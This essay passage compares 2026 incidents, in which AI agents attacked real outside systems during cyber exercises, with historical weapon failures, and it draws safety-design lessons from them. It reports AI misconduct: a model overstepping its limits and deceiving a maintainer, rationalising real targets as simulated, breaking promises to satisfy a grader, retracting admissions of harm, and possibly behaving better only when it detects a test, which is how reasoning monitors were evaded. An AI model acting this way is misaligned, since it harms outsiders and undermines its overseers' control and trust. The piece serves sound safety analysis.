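| 16 corrections and an explicit ban (AISI) | Attacked in 3 of 25 runs |

The placement of the corrections most likely explains why one line stopped the original plan in Anthropic's experiment while 16 corrections did nothing in AISI's. Anthropic put its line in the last thing the model read before acting. AISI put its corrections in a long summary that also contained statements contradicting them, and then let the model work for up to 50 more steps. The fading effect of Anthropic's reminder fits this explanation. So correct information in the model's notes was not enough in AISI's experiment, but a different correction might have worked.

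By the counterfactual test, a constraint was missing, because a ban prevented most of the attacks and better information prevented none. But that is not enough to call the case a specification error, because Mythos 5 has no written rule that an investigator could check. Its task was to retrieve hidden data, and whatever made attacking a stranger an acceptable way to do that came from its training.

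Unlike a faulty hydrophone, which gives a false reading regardless of what the torpedo is doing, Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly but usually did not while it was in the middle of the task. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one item at a time, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the systems as real for about 1 per cent of its actions. AISI found the same bias in the model's arguments. All the clearly invalid ones favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the task to continue.

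These experiments are limited because they took place in simulations, began partway through a run that had already gone wrong, and relied on other AI models for much of the grading. Still, they differ from the Gaza Valley strike, which the controller would almost certainly have called off if he had known who was on the ridge. Mythos 5 carried on in conditions where its own answers identified the target as a real person.

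### Models that follow the grader

One possible source of such behaviour is reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is a proxy for what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, asked whether a model can come to pursue high scores from the grader for their own sake, which they call reward-seeking.

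This is hard to detect, because a model that does what its developers intend and a model that does what the grader rewards will behave identically whenever the two agree. The researchers separated them in three steps:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy further on invented documents which implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse.
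3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor, and compared how often each did so.

The researchers used documents because a capable model may treat a preference stated in its instructions as a test. The models were copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

| Copy of o3 | Broke promise when grader seemed to reward completion | Broke promise when grader seemed to reward honesty | Difference |
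| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a second experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared an ordinary version of another OpenAI model with one trained in how to cheat tests. The ordinary version shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 points, and the trained version by 86.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model depend more on what it expects a grader to reward. It is weaker evidence about released products, which go through safety training. The trend in o3 was also stronger on some tasks than on others. This evidence does not explain what Mythos 5 did. AISI suspects the cause was training that favours finishing tasks, but calls its evidence indirect. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training runs, but these did not become more common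 as training went on, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

The designers of the T5 knowingly chose propeller noise as their proxy. OpenAI chose a grader, but did not intend to produce a model that would break its word to satisfy a grader. Developers usually fix a bad proxy by adding training examples in which the proxy and the real goal call for different behavior. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may fail here, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score well on the new examples too.

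### State what must not be hit

The clearest lesson from the weapons is that designers should write down what the system must leave alone, even when it seems obvious. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people. Cyber Daily quotes its explanation that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. That was an unwritten assumption, like the assumption that a Mark 24 torpedo would enter the water only when a pilot released it. In AISI's experiment, writing the prohibition down cut attacks from every run to 3 in 25.

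But a sentence in a model's instructions is a much weaker safeguard than a floor switch on a torpedo. If a ban fails in 12 per cent of runs, and the runs are independent:

chance of at least one attack in ten runs = 1 − 0.88^10 = about 72 per cent

With only 25 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 31 per cent. The most important constraints should therefore work whatever the model does, as end-stops would have done at Lohatlha. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet, as it had intended.

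A prohibition also works better if the system has a permitted way to finish or give up. AISI's exercises had no apparent solution because of a configuration error, and AISI thought this had pushed the models toward more extreme methods. One of Anthropic's models broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

No list of prohibitions will be complete. The designers of the Mark 24 had to protect ships from a weapon that could only steer toward a noise and explode. An agent with internet access can do harm in far more ways than anyone could list, and cutting off its access makes it useless for most of the work people want from it.

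### Check what a safety proxy measures

The arming device on Tang's torpedo measured how far the torpedo had run instead of how far it was from the submarine. Some AI monitors have a similar weakness. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have caught the company's other incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. The monitor used the model's description of its actions as a proxy for their effects, and the description did not match the effects in the case where a warning was most needed.

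Safety tests are also proxies. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the three newer Claude models in 1 per cent or less.

The newer models' lower attack rates are less encouraging because these models were also much more likely to write that they might be in a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The lower rates may reflect better behaviour or a better ability to recognise a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a related reason. In 89 per cent of runs, its reasoning described the responses it was getting as fabricated.

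A navy can check a torpedo's arming device by firing the torpedo with a dummy warhead and measuring how far it travels before arming, but nobody has an equally independent way to measure what a model would do if it detected no sign of a test. Researchers can make their simulations more realistic or study the activity inside the model, though Anthropic treats its own results from studying that activity as weak evidence. Discarding the models' written reasoning because it is an imperfect proxy would not help, since AISI found it crucial to understanding the incident.

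### Make defaults safe

A system should start, or restart, in the state that does the least damage if nobody checks it. The GPS receiver near Kandahar restarted in a dangerous state for a controller directing bombs. The setting that mattered in the 2026 incidents was the internet connection, which was open by mistake in Anthropic's case. AISI had turned its connection on deliberately, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

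A better default would be to keep the connection closed until someone opens it for a stated reason, and to test it before every run by trying to reach the outside world. Reading the written instructions is not enough. In Anthropic's exercises, anyone who relied on them would have wrongly concluded that there was no internet access.

AISI had a reason for its old default, though. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions" to find out what they can do, including whether criminals could misuse them. A model without internet access may look less dangerous than it is. Restricting a system had much worse consequences on the frigate Stark, whose Phalanx gun was in standby when missiles hit the ship.

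The safe default also depends on the job. An agent that stops whenever something is unclear will rarely harm a stranger, but if it stops halfway through moving a hospital's records, it may leave them in a worse state than if it had continued.

### Count exposures

Patriot's two mistakes seem frequent when compared with nine enemy missiles and rare when compared with 41,000 friendly flights. Counts of AI incidents also need to be compared with the number of runs examined. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's count of 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two exercises. Mythos 5 made 43 of those attempts and acted outside its limits in nine. Anthropic found its first three incidents, which involved six runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet.

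| Count | Failures | Opportunities | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's first search | 6 runs | 141,000 transcripts | about 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI, all agents | 19 instances | 122 attempts | about 1 in 6 |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 runs | 43 runs | about 1 in 5 |

The rates differ by a factor of thousands, mostly because the opportunities were different. Anthropic's figure covers every exercise where access seemed possible, while AISI's comes from two exercises with an open connection and no apparent solution. Neither is the rate for ordinary use. Estimating that would require counting how often agents get stuck on a task while they have the means to do harm outside it.

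Anthropic's first search was also incomplete because it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. A later search covered 481 million transcripts, and an AI model reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

A clean record calls for the same caution. If a model completes 300 test runs without an attack, its true attack rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 10,000 attacks.

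Even an accurate error count goes out of date when the system changes. Patriot's error rate stayed relevant while its software was in use, but AI developers now replace their models every few months, and each new model needs a new count. Failures may also be correlated. Every copy of a model has the same training, so an unusual situation that causes errors in one copy will probably cause errors in the others, as radar interference may have done in two Patriot batteries at once.

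### Give supervisors time and information

Wiener worried about machines that act too fast for people. Tang's crew had twenty seconds, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute. The AI agents of 2026 were slow by comparison. Anthropic's runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. AISI's agents were active from 25 to 28 July, but its security team noticed only on the last day, when unusual amounts of data were leaving its systems.

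The supervisors had plenty of time, but nobody was looking at the right information. Mythos 5's run in Anthropic's exercise contained 1,881 actions, and a person reading one per minute would need about 31 hours to get through them. Software should instead watch for a few important events, such as a first connection to an outside system, and the agent should have to wait for approval before steps that are hard to undo. Anthropic reports that its newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch the kind of behaviour seen in these incidents.

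Asking the agent what it is doing is much less reliable. When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of real harm, Anthropic's researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the concession in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 per cent. It was also twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. A Patriot operator could check a track's speed on a display that showed the same figure regardless of who would read it.

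More requests for approval would not necessarily make an agent safer. An agent's supervisor may have more time to react than the Patriot operators Hawley studied, but someone who has approved 200 harmless requests in a row is unlikely to read the next one carefully. The requests need to be few and to include enough information for the supervisor to tell when to refuse.

### Rules that nobody wrote

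The comparison with weapons is weakest for finding and repairing faults. An engineer with access to Patriot's criteria could list the speeds and angles they covered, notice that a descending jet fell within them, and enter narrower ones. A language model's developers have no such list. They write the instructions, choose the training material and design the grader, but training produces the behaviour, and they have to infer the model's goals from what it does and writes.

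Samuel's assurance that a machine's intentions are those of its programmer, "as specified in advance", is therefore hard to apply to o3. Nobody at OpenAI specified that it should keep or break a promise according to what a grader seemed to reward. Wiener's prediction that designers would lose track of how their machines reach conclusions has held up better.

People can read a rule and still fail to foresee its effects. The US Navy had captured T5s to take apart, but could not explain until after the war why they weaved so widely around a noisemaker. Patriot's criteria were secret, so the people most at risk from them could not read them at all. But once investigators had found a fault in a written rule, they could change that part and leave the rest alone. To fix a model, Anthropic can only train it differently and test it again. In its simulated version of the exercise, two newer models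 took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. That is a meaningful improvement if it carries over to the real world, but nobody could have calculated it beforehand from the change in training.

In one respect, language models are easier to correct than weapons. Once a T5 torpedo was running, nobody could correct it if it homed in on the U-boat that had fired it. But a person can correct an AI agent in plain words in the middle of a task. Mythos 5 stopped nine times out of ten when the last thing it read was a reminder of its limits.
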